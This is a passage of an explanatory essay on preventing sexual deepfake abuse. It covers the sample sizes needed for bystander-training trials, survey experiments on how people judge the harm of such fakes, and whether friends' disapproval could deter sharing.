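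A trial of bystander training could measure whether pupils disapprove of fakes, whether they say they would object, whether they do object, and whether their classmates share fewer fakes as a result. Each outcome is closer to the abuse than the one before it. Questionnaires can measure the first two cheaply, but measuring the last requires a large trial because most pupils never share a fake.

In the Spanish survey, 9% of those aged 16 to 19 had shared one. Suppose a programme cut that to 6%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need about

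7.84 × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.09 − 0.06)² ≈ 1,200 pupils

This assumes the researchers can assign each pupil separately. Bystander training works through the whole peer group, so they would have to assign entire schools. Because pupils at the same school tend to behave alike, the trial would then need more pupils. If each school supplied 100 pupils and 2% of the variation in sharing lay between schools, each group would need almost three times as many, or about 3,600 pupils from 36 schools. A school that tries a programme on two classes can find out whether attitudes improved, but it will learn almost nothing about whether the programme reduced sharing.

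### How people judge sexual deepfakes

Scenario experiments show how an audience might react to a fake. For *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia one AI-generated nude of an invented person. The person was a Black, East Asian or white man or woman, assigned at random. Participants imagined that someone had used an app to make the nude from a photograph on the person's social media page and then posted it there. They then rated harm, blame and responsibility from 1 to 5.

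| Group | Harm from making the fake | Harm from sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Female target | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Male target | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Rated by women | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Rated by men | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| Rated by Americans | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Rated by British participants | 4.17 | 4.23 |
| Rated by Australians | 4.19 | 4.22 |

The differences are small. Ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary) between male and female participants, and by about a fifth between male and female targets. Men also held the perpetrator slightly less responsible. Participants did not blame female targets more than male ones, which the researchers had expected. The target's race made no overall difference, but Americans thought making the fake harmed a Black woman less (3.78) than an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11).

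Even the men rated the harm about 4 out of 5 on average, so a man who assumes that other men will find a fake harmless may be wrong about many of them. But the participants averaged 51 years old and answered in private, whereas someone who shares a fake as a joke may be sending it to a small group of 19-year-olds who can see one another's replies.

*It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) found that respondents considered fakes of intimate partners less acceptable than fakes of celebrities, and fakes made for distribution less acceptable than those made for personal use. The study appears to use the same sample as the three-country survey of perpetrators, in which current and former partners were nevertheless the most common targets. General disapproval doesn't stop everyone, perhaps because the people who share fakes of a partner care more about a few friends' opinions, or about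 hurting her.

Fido, Rao and Harper, in *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*, found similar leniency in two British studies with 290 and 364 participants. People judged a sexual deepfake less severely if the target was a celebrity or a man, or if the maker kept it for his own gratification. In the first study, participants also rated how likely they would be to make and share a fake of an attractive acquaintance who had no sexual interest in them, if they could not be caught.

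Participants with more psychopathic traits, such as shallow emotions and a lack of empathy, judged the abuse more leniently and were more willing to commit it. Four groups of these traits correlated with willingness to share at 0.26 to 0.42. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in willingness.

The same data are a reason for caution about lessons that rely on empathy. People who thought the target would suffer more were less willing to make a fake (a correlation of −0.28), but the link with willingness to share was weaker (−0.12). Some people may understand the harm but not care, or care less about it than about their friends' attention.

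In Scimex's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation*, the researcher Hollett argues that attitudes that excuse harm are a promising target for prevention because they are easier to change than personality. The study measured attitudes to sharing and requesting intimate images within people's own networks, so its findings may apply less to people who post fakes of strangers. It was also correlational and did not test whether changing these attitudes would change behaviour.

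### Would disapproval remove the reward?

None of these experiments varied the audience's reaction, so they did not test whether a friend's disapproval stops someone from sharing a second fake. The warnings and the lesson changed what a potential sharer read, and onlookers in the scenario studies gave their private opinions.

The earlier model can illustrate how much disapproval it might take to stop someone from sharing a fake. Suppose the joker expects one point of regard from each of six friends, loses one point because he would regret hurting the target, and faces a sanction of two points. He shares the fake because 6 − 1 is more than 2. He still shares it if one friend stops laughing, but not if three do. He also keeps it to himself if two friends object and each objection takes away as much regard as a laugh would have added. These numbers are invented, but they show why two objectors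 may succeed where one would fail.

His decision depends on how he expects his friends to react. If they object unexpectedly, it is too late to prevent the first fake, though their objection may prevent the next. The group can also find reasons to dismiss an objection, as Deon's did.

To test this without harming a real person, researchers could use images of invented people, as Eaton and colleagues did. They could show participants a simulated group chat in which someone posts a fake, randomly vary whether the other members laugh, say nothing or object, and see whether participants pass the image on or post one of their own. Testing real groups of friends would be more realistic, but researchers would have to make sure the experiment didn't teach anyone to enjoy the practice.

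A simpler measure would be to tell young men what their friends privately think of fakes. This could work if many of them dislike fakes and wrongly believe that the others enjoy them, as the theory of homosocial bonding suggests. In a group that does enjoy them, the same information would reassure the person sharing them. Organisers would therefore need to survey each group first and withhold the results if its members enjoyed fakes.

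Disapproval is much less likely to stop a harasser or a seller, because neither depends much on his friends' approval. A harasser can also avoid his friends' reaction by sending the fake only to the target or her employer.
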